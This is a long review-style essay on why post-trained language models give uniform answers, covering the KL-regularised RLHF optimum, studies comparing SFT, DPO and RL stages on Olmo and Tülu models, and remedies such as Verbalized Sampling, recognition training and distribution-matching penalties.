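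This result describes the path of training without a KL penalty. It is consistent with the result that answers with equal rewards keep their original odds, because that result describes the optimum with the penalty. The penalty discourages any drift from the original ratio, so the optimum for the two good answers is still 5 to 3.

Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they say collapse is inevitable regardless of regularisation, since they later concede that a KL penalty opposes the pressure towards it, though the penalty needs careful tuning. They also say collapse doesn't depend on unequal rewards. That is true of two good answers with equal rewards while a worse one remains, as in the example, but if all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and nothing changes.

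The proposed remedy is to divide each answer's reward by how often the answer occurs, which cancels the extra boost for common answers. In a test on a small grid with four equally good goals, standard training ended up mostly at one goal, even with an entropy bonus, while the corrected version spread across all four. The test shows that the effect can occur outside the equation. A language model differs from both the grid and the equation because its answers share parameters, so a change that favours one answer can also make many others more or less likely.

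### From the formulas to real training

The formula for the optimum is proven, and three results follow directly from it: the odds of one answer over another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards, the odds stay the same as in the reference model when the rewards are equal, and every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. The power of 1 + α/β follows only if the reward has the form that Zhang and colleagues assume. The drift towards common answers is proven for an idealised learner without a penalty.

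That real training gets close to these results is a hypothesis. Developers often end training early, so the models people use may be well short of the optimum. Another hypothesis is that raters and reward models prefer balanced surveys by a similar margin on most open questions. Without that preference, the formulas predict uniform answers but not this particular template.

Even the penalty may differ from the one in the formula, because programs can't compute the KL divergence exactly over all possible answers and have to estimate it from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined four ways of adding such an estimate to training and found that only one gives the correct gradient on average. In another, the penalty's gradient averages to zero, so a developer who sets β to 0.1 is in effect training without a penalty. The method used in the popular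 algorithm GRPO also gives a biased gradient. Their experiments used reasoning tasks, mainly mathematics, and did not measure the variety of opinions, but their analysis still means that we can't tell from a published β how strongly a model was held to its starting point.

Dierking and colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to testing the theory on questions of value. They used everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as putting personal choice first or putting the group first. They then trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side or the other. For RLHF, they calculated the reward and the penalty exactly over the two options, which avoids the problem of estimating the penalty.

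As the theory predicts, the side favoured in training became more dominant with more training or a weaker penalty, even when the model had initially leaned the other way. The effect also carried over to subjects left out of training and to answers in the model's own words, although all the training questions were multiple-choice. The preferences in the standard runs were unanimous, so those runs don't show that a 55% majority would have had the same effect.

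Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward model, made the models choose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the data. A one-sided default can therefore develop before preference training begins.

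## Which stage of training narrows the answers

People often blame RLHF for the uniformity of chat models. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, calls a severe loss of diversity "a side effect of preference-learning approaches like RLHF". The mathematics of preference training makes this plausible, but the explanation also depends on claims that only experiments can test. Answers must still be varied when preference training starts and become narrower during it. The narrowing must come from the method, and not just from the data developers use with it. The base model must also not already favour the answers that come to dominate, because then preference training would only bring out an existing tendency.

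### The model that OpenAI had not trained with RLHF

The explanation spread partly because of a mistake. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, published in November 2022 by a researcher writing as Janus, described the responses of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. Asked "Are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, the model kept replying that there is no one answer, often giving its tokens probabilities above 99%. It replied almost identically to "Are AIs real?" The older base model davinci gave much more varied answers.

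Janus then changed words in the middle of an answer and let the model continue. The model worked the change into its next sentences and returned to nearly the same ending, that "it is up to the individual to decide". One version concluded that bugs are probably real, but only after several such changes.

Janus first suspected that the model had learned a stock reply to controversial questions from its fine-tuning examples. But the model also kept giving the same ending to a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, and the examples were unlikely to include a similar story. In the post's original title, Janus attributed the behavior to RLHF.

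Less than two weeks later, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) reported that OpenAI had trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF. The training data consisted of answers that people wrote and model outputs that raters scored 7 out of 7. But Jan Leike of OpenAI told a commenter that these outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, fine-tuning on their outputs could have passed on its effects.

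In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. When asked for a random number, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, and text-davinci-003 did not. Across several prompts, no model consistently had the highest entropy. The post took this as evidence that teachers trained with RLHF had not caused text-davinci-002's collapse. But text-davinci-003 came out later, so it can't have been one of those teachers.

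A commenter objected that text-davinci-003 was far harder to steer away from its usual kind of poem, and that next-token entropy can stay high even when every story ends the same way. Janus had described such a case, an anecdote from the researcher Paul Christiano. OpenAI had accidentally trained a model too hard towards cheerful text, and its stories ended in a wedding party whatever the prompt. This is an extreme form of template collapse, and it did come from training on a reward. But that training was overdone, and ordinary preference training may not have the same effect.

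### RLHF against supervised fine-tuning

In a controlled comparison in 2023, Kirk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT alone and then with RLHF added. They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in both wording and meaning, while summaries of different posts were only slightly more alike.

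They also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model, which did not make summaries of different posts more alike. The reward model's scores therefore can't fully explain that similarity, and something about the reinforcement learning must add to it.

So preference training can narrow a model's outputs, but the study is weaker evidence about essays. A test of whether summaries contradicted one another found no meaningful difference between the methods. Early tests on general instructions also found none, possibly because the measures suit short texts better than long ones. The comparison also left out the base model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

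In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty reduced both variety and performance, even though it should keep a model closer to the SFT model and preserve more variety. The formula for the optimum evidently doesn't reliably predict what a particular training run will do.

### From the base model to the finished model

Later studies attributed the loss of variety in stories to DPO, in creative tasks to reward-based training, and in reasoning to SFT. Karouzos and colleagues point out that none of these studies separated the effect of the training method from that of the training data. The Olmo 3 family allows a better comparison, because its Think and Instruct lines go through the same kinds of training on different data.

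They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six "RL-Zero" models, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Each version gave 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries and programming to fiction and contested topics. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

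| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all the loss of variety came before preference training. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That model retained 38% of the base model's variety, and the second round of SFT raised this to 62%. SFT can therefore increase variety as well as reduce it.

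Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Think's examples came from two teacher models, while Instruct's came from several sources. This is plausible, but nobody varied only the number of teachers. The datasets also differ in subject matter and in whether they include reasoning, and retraining a collapsed model may have its own effects.

DPO then removed 23 of Instruct's remaining 62 points (37%), but only 11% of what was left in Think, whose answers were already more alike. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO has little effect when a model's answers are alike because the preferred and rejected answers differ little. The two lines also used different preference pairs, which may account for part of the gap.

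The RL-Zero result is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make answers uniform, but it is much weaker evidence about RLHF. Most of these models were trained with rewards for mathematics, code or following instructions, which don't favor any one kind of essay on free will. A model judge chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time, so the training may have hardly changed how they write.

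### Different words, similar content

The loss was especially large on questions of value. On PRISM, the collection that includes contested topics, the Think line lost 78% of the variety in its answers. Its answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, but the Instruct line's answers did not, so Instruct's positions seem to have converged along with its phrasing.

Across all tasks, the effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, but variety of wording usually stayed the same or rose. In fiction, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think line, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone comparing two of these stories might notice the different sentences and miss the similar content.

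Another possible cause of the base model's low wording score is that base models often get stuck repeating a few sentences. The researchers also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. The repetition and the low temperature make the rise in the wording score harder to interpret than the fall in the meaning score.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing out reasoning makes answers alike by inserting an empty reasoning block, so that the Think models answered directly. Accuracy fell by as much as 32% on the harder tasks, but variety did not recover at any stage. The largest increase in embedding distance was only 0.046, in fiction. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's parameters and that changing how the model is used can't fix it alone. The experiment supports this only for the reasoning step, because it kept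 the rest of the chat format and did not test other ways of prompting.

### Separating errors from real narrowing

Some of the lost variety was worthless. If a model gives eight different wrong answers to a sum and training removes them, its answers become more alike and nobody has lost anything. On six tasks that a program can mark, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety twice, once among all 16 answers and once among the correct ones:

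share of the loss that is real narrowing = fall in variety among correct answers / fall in variety among all answers

If the average distance between answers falls from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers, and from 0.20 to 0.10 among correct ones, then half of the drop is real narrowing and the other half comes from removing errors.

The share of the loss that came from real narrowing depended heavily on the task. It was 83% on instructions with checkable requirements, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming benchmarks. So Lake and colleagues' view that post-training mostly removes poor text may be true only for some tasks.

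The same calculation is impossible for questions about free will because they have no answer key. Suppose a base model writes 16 responses, of which four turn into lists of exam questions and two contradict themselves. Removing these six is uncontroversial. But a judge might also reject a blunt defence of hard determinism as unhelpful, as a language model might, and would then count the loss of that position as an improvement in quality.

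Researchers could instead have raters with different philosophical views check that answers meet minimum standards, such as staying on the question and avoiding contradictions. The narrowing among answers that pass would be an upper limit on the real loss, because some coherent but poor essays would still count as variety.

### A river, a thief and a sandwich

The Olmo comparison shows at which stage answers become less varied, but not where the remaining answers come from. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn to favour certain answers in pretraining, and that post-training reveals and strengthens this tendency.

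They began with the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, drawing 50 answers to each after every stage of post-training. Besides Olmo 3, they used Tülu 3, a family of open chat models built on Llama 3.1. The scores are average similarities:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
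| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is already strong after SFT and that later stages add only modestly to it. This fits Olmo better than Tülu. Schaeffer and colleagues found that model answers expressing different ideas typically have similarity scores between 0.70 and 0.72, and the smaller Tülu model's answers were still in that range after SFT. DPO then reduced the distance between its answers by about a third, from 0.294 to 0.198. However, the requests with the most uniform answers after SFT tended to remain the most uniform afterwards.

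To see what SFT contributes, the researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the format "[topic] is a [comparison]", but none covered the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still favoured certain comparisons, most often calling time a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map. Its answers about hope were more varied. On average, the most common comparison made up 39% of answers.

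They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor was already the model's most common one, its average share rose from 39% to 69%, but when it was the sixth most common, its share reached only 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt food metaphors at all. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, it never made that comparison and still compared time to a river 48% of the time.

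However, the model did learn an implausible metaphor about time when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. Fortier and colleagues still conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. They consider even one example a strong test, because models converge on many answers that never occur in the post-training data.

That conclusion goes too far. Five copies are about half a percent of this small dataset, and the same share of Olmo 3's 2.3 million reasoning examples would be more than 11,000. The comparison is rough because the number of copies may matter more than their share, but developers could easily include thousands of balanced surveys without intending to.

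The researchers also asked base models to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", with or without the opening "Sure! Happy to help." With that opening, the Llama base model answered "a river" 87% of the time, while the Olmo and Qwen base models answered "a thief" 85% and 76% of the time, respectively. Without it, answers were more varied. Parikh also found that base models usually rank the common one-word answers as the most likely, though SFT causes the largest shift towards giving them.

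These results show that a strong preference can exist before a developer starts post-training, but not that it comes from human writing. Recent pretraining data may include instructions and chatbot answers, and Fortier and colleagues suggest this as a reason Qwen needed less prompting to converge. If so, a base model's preference could come partly from other models' post-training.

### Caused or revealed

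"Caused" and "revealed" sound like alternatives, but both can be true. Imagine a base model that continues a question about free will in the style of an assistant 10% of the time and in other styles 90% of the time. It gives a balanced survey in 90% of the assistant-style answers and 10% of the others. Its overall rate of surveys is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

or 18%. If post-training makes the model always write like an assistant and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 90%. Post-training has revealed a habit that was already there, and it has also caused a fivefold increase in surveys.

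Post-training would contribute something more if it pushed the rate above 90% or changed the favourite kind of answer. There is some evidence that it changes the favourite. The Olmo base model's favourite was to call time a thief, but all the examples Fortier and colleagues print from the tuned Olmo models compare it to a river. They found that favourites often change between the base and tuned versions of Llama too, and suggest that a base model holds several competing associations.

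The prompt can determine which of these associations the model uses and how much its answers vary. When the researchers showed the Llama base model three well-known metaphors before asking about time, 82% of its answers compared time to a river. With three less conventional examples, that share fell to 27%, and most of the remaining answers were spread over 26 other comparisons.

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) studied how post-training changes this dependence on context. They asked Olmo 2 and Tülu 3 models for random numbers, dice rolls and similar outputs, using 100 lead-ins for each task. Some lead-ins were playful, such as "drum roll... your lucky number is:", and others were formal. They drew 2,000 answers per lead-in.

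The base models favoured different numbers depending on the lead-in. After SFT, the lead-in hardly mattered, and all 100 distributions resembled one the base model had produced for a particular lead-in. DPO and reinforcement learning mostly concentrated probability further on the same numbers. Samanta and colleagues compare this to a liquid crystallising around a seed.

The comparison is suggestive, but they identified the seed after training, by searching the 100 base distributions for the one closest to the SFT model's. With so many candidates, a fairly close match is likely. Predicting the seed before SFT would be a harder test. They also couldn't find a seed for metaphors about time, although later training again concentrated probability on answers that were common after SFT. The account is therefore less well supported for open-ended writing than for dice rolls.

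### How far the studies conflict

Both main studies find considerable convergence after SFT. They disagree mostly about what more varied fine-tuning data would achieve. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing examples from more teachers, but Fortier and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem.

Their experiments don't settle the disagreement because they change different things. Karouzos and colleagues keep the model family, size and sampling settings the same, but Think and Instruct differ in whole datasets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the teachers. Fortier and colleagues control the relevant examples exactly, but they add only a few to a fixed set and say they haven't tested broad changes to the data. A model could fail to pick up one odd metaphor from a few examples and still learn a style that appears in most of its training data.

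The Olmo results give each side some support. Broader data came with much more variety after SFT, but both lines finished at about the same level, 38% and 34%. Later training removed all of Instruct's advantage, so changing the SFT data alone may not be enough. SFT data might also influence which individual words a model favors. In 199 attempts to have the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 base model pick a word, Parikh never got "serendipity", but after SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%. The SFT data included a simulated random-word tool that returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Nobody retrained the model without those examples, so this is only a correlation.

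Post-training can also change a preference, not just expose it. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments on everyday decisions, training towards one side made that side dominant even in models that had leaned the other way. In Parikh's census, DeepSeek v3.2 gave far more unusual answers than an earlier version, although the two share their original pretraining.

The most plausible account is that pretraining supplies the candidate answers, SFT makes one of them the default in most contexts, and preference training strengthens that default or selects among the remaining candidates. If so, RLHF is not the only cause of the collapse, at least in these open models, because answers start to narrow before it begins. But the newer studies tested DPO and rewards for checkable tasks, not RLHF with a reward model trained on human preferences. The most widely used chat models may depend much more on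 such reward models, and how much this contributes to the narrowing of their answers is unknown.

### An experiment on philosophical questions

None of these studies measured whether answers on free will and lying follow the same sequence of moves. Such a template is a way of organising ideas, so it could come from a different stage of training than a preference for a particular idea, such as rivers.

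A direct test would start with one base model and fine-tune several copies on the same questions, with the same number of examples, changing only the philosophical answers:

| Philosophical answers in the SFT data | Expected if pretraining fixes the template | Expected if the SFT data fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| None, and varied layouts on other subjects | Balanced surveys appear anyway | Layouts remain varied |
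| One-sided essays only | Surveys keep returning | One-sided essays become the default |
| Surveys from eight teachers with different layouts | The answers settle on one layout | Several layouts survive |

Each copy would then go through preference training with three sets of pairs: one favouring surveys, one favouring firm verdicts and one in which layout was unrelated to preference. If surveys came to dominate even with the third set, the raters' taste for surveys could not be the cause. Comparing DPO with RLHF on the same pairs would separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

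Researchers would need to test the base model with many prompts, including the openings of essays, forum posts and assistant replies, because a single prompt might produce only one kind of answer. They should give the tuned models the same prompts, with and without the chat format. Each version should answer many questions several times, and the researchers should score layout, arguments and stance separately. Comparing the answers with human essays on the same questions would show how much of the shared structure comes from the task.

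## Whether other answers can still be drawn out

A chat model that always surveys the positions on free will has a narrow default, but it may still be able to write a good case for hard determinism when a user asks for one. If it can't, it has also lost an ability. Dierking and colleagues call the narrow default "default collapse" and the lost ability "steerability loss", and point out that neither implies the other. A narrow default may do little harm. In their example, an assistant suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan, then switches to vegan ones.

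Asking the same question many times can't distinguish between the two conditions. In an extreme case from *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests for a single travel destination produced only two different places, while one request for a distribution produced about 35. In *CogGym* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro came much closer to the spread of human answers when asked to predict the spread than when asked the same question repeatedly.

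### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their account of typicality bias, uses this gap between describing and sampling. On free will it would work like this:

1. The system prompt tells the model to write five possible responses to each query, each with a probability, sampled at random from the full distribution.
2. The user asks, "Does free will exist?"
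3. The model writes all five answers in one reply and puts a number next to each.
4. The user reads all five, or a program picks one, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
5. For a larger set, the program repeats the call. In their writing tests, Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers per prompt, five at a time.

The reply might look like this, with invented numbers:

| What the answer argues | Stated probability |
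|---|---|
| Free will exists and is compatible with determinism | 0.45 |
| There are several positions and no settled verdict | 0.25 |
| Prior causes determine everything, so nobody is free | 0.15 |
| People are free, and prior causes do not determine all their choices | 0.10 |
| The question is confused | 0.05 |

If the program draws from this list in proportion to the probabilities, the answers have about 2 bits of variety in stance, even if the model writes the same list every time. The program supplies the randomness, so the model only has to describe the alternatives. To get unusual answers, the prompt can also require each one to have a probability below 0.10, which would exclude the first four here.

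Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to differences in the most typical reply to each request. The most typical reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one stereotyped joke, while a reply to a request for a distribution of jokes has to contain several. To test this explanation, they had Claude 4 Sonnet state a distribution over the 50 US states. Averaged over ten trials, the distribution was close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of pretraining text.

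Nobody has a comparable reference for free will, so it isn't clear what a model's stated probabilities for different answers would mean. The model writes them as text, and they need not match the probabilities it uses to generate tokens. A probability of 0.15 for hard determinism could be a guess about what share of philosophers believe it, how often people write such answers, or how likely it is to be true. A program that uses these numbers to pick answers would therefore be relying on a quantity nobody has defined.

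### Gains in variety and quality

In tests on poems, stories and jokes with models from 2025, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in meaning as ordinary prompts. Asked to continue a story from the words "Without a goodbye", a model with an ordinary prompt wrote three times about a woman called Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, its continuations were about an email from a friend who was moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

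Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Another language model judged writing quality. The basic version of the method lowered it somewhat, mostly in smaller models. Versions that also asked the model to reason first, or that spread the requests over several turns, improved it in larger models.

Human raters also noticed the greater variety. They scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

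| Task | One text per request | A list of texts | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all the gain for jokes, but most of the gain for poems and stories came when the prompt also asked for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from the probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for all of them covered 92.8% of the possible answers, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. A plain request in the system prompt covered only 76.3%, so the position of the instruction seems to have mattered more than the probabilities. Someone who wants several views of free will may do about as well by just asking for them.

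The method also gives some evidence about what post-training removes. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 across its training stages. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed around 30%, about two thirds of the base model's level. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the DPO model must still have been able to write much more varied poems than it wrote by default.

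### Rewording the request

Rewording a request for one answer can also draw out more variety. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" a topic, using the same twelve topics and 15 recent models as in their main experiment. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different one.

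Each rewording produced more varied answers than the original prompt in about 80% to 92% of comparisons across three embedding-based measures. The poet prompt had the largest effect. It also produced the shortest answers, so extra length can't explain the gain.

The gain in ideas was less certain. A language model assigned each answer to one core idea where it could. Under the two strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classified answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share of answers the model couldn't classify also roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of those may contain new ideas, and others may just be obscure. The researchers did not measure the quality of the answers.

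They argue that a change of prompt can make unusual metaphors more common, because some already appear under the original prompt. The argument holds for the models as a group, but they did not check whether each model had alternatives of its own. Most of the unusual metaphors came from the five models that answered with a menu.

### Positions or only labels

A model could write "hard determinism, 0.15" because hard determinism often appears in lists of views about free will. Naming a position is much weaker evidence of ability than defending it.

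With Verbalized Sampling, the model writes out each response in full, so the alternatives in the writing tests were actual stories and poems. A test with mathematics problems gives indirect evidence that varied outputs have substance. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 competition-style problems and trained smaller models on them. Without this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. Their average fell to 30.6% after training on problems requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with problems from plain lists and 36.1% with problems from Verbalized Sampling.

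None of these tasks was philosophical. The closest evidence comes from studies of debate, in which models argued either side when told to, and wrote essays that split evenly between the two sides when told to vary their claims. So current models can argue for the main positions on public controversies, not just name them. To find out whether the defences are any good, researchers could ask for an essay defending each position and fail any that soon turns back into a survey. Philosophers who hold that position could then judge whether the essay uses their best argument and answers the objection they take most seriously.

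### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues' experiments on everyday decisions also show how a model can lose the ability to take the other side. The decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open, cover six dimensions of cultural values. For each dimension, they trained one copy of each model towards each end. They used SFT on all three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. For testing, they held out all the questions about work and family and a third of the others.

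At intervals during training, the researchers asked the model the questions neutrally and then with an instruction to follow a stated principle "without exception". A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the action that fit the stated principle at both ends of the dimension.

SFT quickly made the trained side the default and also reduced steerability. Llama was steerable on 88% of test questions before training, 27% after 48 updates and 0.9% at the end. By then, it almost always gave the trained side's answer, whichever principle it was told to follow.

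When Llama answered in its own words instead of picking an option, it lost less of its ability to take the untrained side when told to. A language model rated how well these answers followed the instruction, from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Llama's score fell from 6.28 to 4.89 late in training and finished at 5.12. The multiple-choice result alone would greatly overstate the loss, because Llama could still, on average, argue for the requested side even though it almost never picked that side in multiple choice.

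DPO showed most clearly that a narrow default differs from a loss of steerability. The default moved almost completely to the trained side at every training strength, but steerability stayed above 80% at the weakest setting and fell below 25% at the strongest. So a model can have a very narrow default and still follow instructions to depart from it.

RLHF also reduced steerability, although these figures are less reliable because many of the trained models gave little probability to either answer letter. The researchers varied how much the simulated raters agreed. At the strongest setting, the trained side became the default on 92% of questions when the raters were unanimous, on 93% when they split 75 to 25, and still on 70% when they split 55 to 45.

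### Failing to recognise the other side

When steering fails, a model might be refusing to give the requested answer, or it might not know which answer the instruction calls for. To tell these cases apart, Dierking and colleagues showed the models a principle and two actions and asked which action fitted the principle. A model that passes this test but doesn't follow the principle is refusing, or at least not deferring. On most questions where steering failed, the models also failed this test. Llama's pass rate fell from 76% of questions to 11%.

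The researchers then trained the final Llama models only on recognition, without asking them to act on any principle. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still defaulted to the trained side on 90% of questions. Steerability recovered almost as well on work and family questions, which neither round of training had included, so the models had not just memorised the right answers. When answering in free text, the models followed instructions slightly better than the original model had, though about 13% of their answers were unusable.

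This doesn't prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability. The researchers acknowledge that the two kinds of prompt are similarly worded, so training on one may carry over to the other. Before training, Llama could follow both principles on more questions than it could recognise, so recognition can't be strictly necessary for steerability.

The link between recognition and steerability is weaker still in a smaller experiment with American survey questions, where the two sides were the majority views of opposing groups. On political questions, one-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised both to about 65%, so it seems to help even where failure to recognise the answer was not the original problem.

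Dierking and colleagues say that their setup is not meant to describe deployed models, whose post-training usually combines many objectives and values. The difference is especially large for philosophical questions, where a developer who rewards balanced surveys trains a model towards the middle of a debate rather than towards one side. Nobody has measured whether this makes the model worse at defending either side.

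*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned versions of the released models Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 on tasks where the prompt gives examples to adapt to, such as one person's answers to a survey. The tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On tests of general knowledge and skill, it was less accurate in only 2 of 24.

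Much of this decline may be overconfidence. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, its accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4% after tuning, but its loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The tuned model identified the most likely answer almost as often as before but gave far too little probability to the others, which looks more like a narrow default than missing knowledge.

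### Setting a target for the mix of positions

Recognition training leaves the default alone. To change the default, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which adds a second penalty to the RLHF objective:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ × KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the share of the model's answers that take each position, q is the mix that the developer wants, and λ is the weight of the new penalty. At the optimum, the share of each position is

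p* ∝ (share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−a) × (target share)^a, with a = λ/(λ + β)

Suppose ordinary RLHF would produce one position in 98% of answers and another in 2%, and the target is an even split. If the two penalties have equal weight, a is 0.5 and the favoured position's share falls to about 88%. If the new penalty has nine times the weight of the other, a is 0.9 and the share falls to about 60%.

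In theory, the penalty changes only how often each position appears. Answers that take the same position keep the relative probabilities that RLHF gave them. So if RLHF has given every defence of hard determinism the same layout, the penalty won't change that.

One language model identifies which questions involve the chosen value, and another places each sampled answer on a seven-point scale. A running count of recent answers shows which points are too rare, and answers at those points earn extra reward. Because the count pools all the relevant questions, a model could meet the target without varying its answers to any one question, for example by always taking one side of the scale on free will and the other side on lying.

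Dierking and colleagues tried the method twice on a small Llama model, each time rewarding one side of one dimension and setting a target distribution for another. In the first run, the share of answers on the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, and divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the share rose from 82% to 91%, and divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Most of the second improvement came from fewer neutral answers, because neither target gave any weight to the middle of the scale. Training toward such a target would push the model away from balanced surveys.

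These results are preliminary and don't show whether the method preserves steerability. The method also requires someone to choose the target, which for free will raises the old problem of whose opinions to count.

### Other training remedies

Sorensen and colleagues proposed a remedy called Spectrum Tuning, which trains a base model on data from more than 90 tasks with many valid outputs. Each training example describes a task and then lists outputs in random order. To predict the first output well, the model has to spread its probability over everything that fits the description, and for later outputs it also has to adapt to the ones it has already seen.

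On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, the resulting models had a lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons. Their accuracy was about the same in 10, better in 3 and worse in 2. But the training only teaches models to match distributions, not to hold a conversation, so it doesn't by itself produce a chat assistant.

Developers can also build variety into the usual kinds of preference training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes DivPO, a form of DPO that marks rare, high-quality answers as preferred and common, low-quality ones as rejected. DARLING, the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), uses reinforcement learning to reward both quality and difference from other answers. Compared with standard training, it raised two models' single-attempt success rates on competition mathematics by 3.5 and 1.9 percentage points,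 and their chances of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts by 7.6 and 10.2 points. Variety did not reduce accuracy there, but answers in mathematics can be checked against a key, unlike answers to open philosophical questions.

Training a model to match human answers can have side effects. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to reproduce the distribution of Americans' opinions. On unseen questions, its average distance from the real distribution fell from 0.22 to 0.13. But when Jo trained the same model on answers from the game show Family Feud, it lost creative ability.

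### Selection or damage

If post-training only selects among answers the base model could already give, the right prompt should bring the others back, but no prompt will if post-training has damaged the model's ability to give them. The poems from Tülu 3 support the first explanation, since a change of prompt recovered two thirds of the base model's variety. The missing third isn't necessarily a sign of damage, because some of a base model's variety comes from incoherent text.

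Even a forceful instruction failed to steer Dierking and colleagues' most heavily trained models. Yet a small amount of recognition training made them steerable again, including on subjects it didn't cover. So little training is unlikely to have rebuilt the ability from nothing. The models had probably kept most of what they needed, but their earlier training had made the default too strong for an instruction to override. Without the extra training, though, a user who can only write prompts still can't make use of that ability.

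A more direct intervention supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, replaced a block of layers in three small chat models with the same layers from their base models, without further training. They chose the block by testing how evenly each combined model picked random digits and letters. Variety in creative writing rose by an average of 42.5% and quality fell by 2.1%. Replacing the same number of layers at the start of the model had little effect, and replacing them at the end made one model much less accurate.

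The new layers came from the base model, so this doesn't prove that the chat models still contained the missing variety. But the remaining layers kept all their post-training and could still produce good, varied text, so the narrowing doesn't seem to be spread evenly through the model. All three models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and larger models may differ.

Selection therefore describes most of what researchers have measured better than loss of access does, though strong one-sided training can cause loss of access. The evidence is mainly about stories, short answers and choices between two actions. The arguments for a philosophical position may be harder to recover than the position itself, because a user can ask for a defence of hard determinism without knowing which arguments to ask for. Asking for low-probability answers might bring out unfamiliar arguments, though nobody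 seems to have tested this on philosophical questions.

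## Does uniform moral reasoning make models more dependable?

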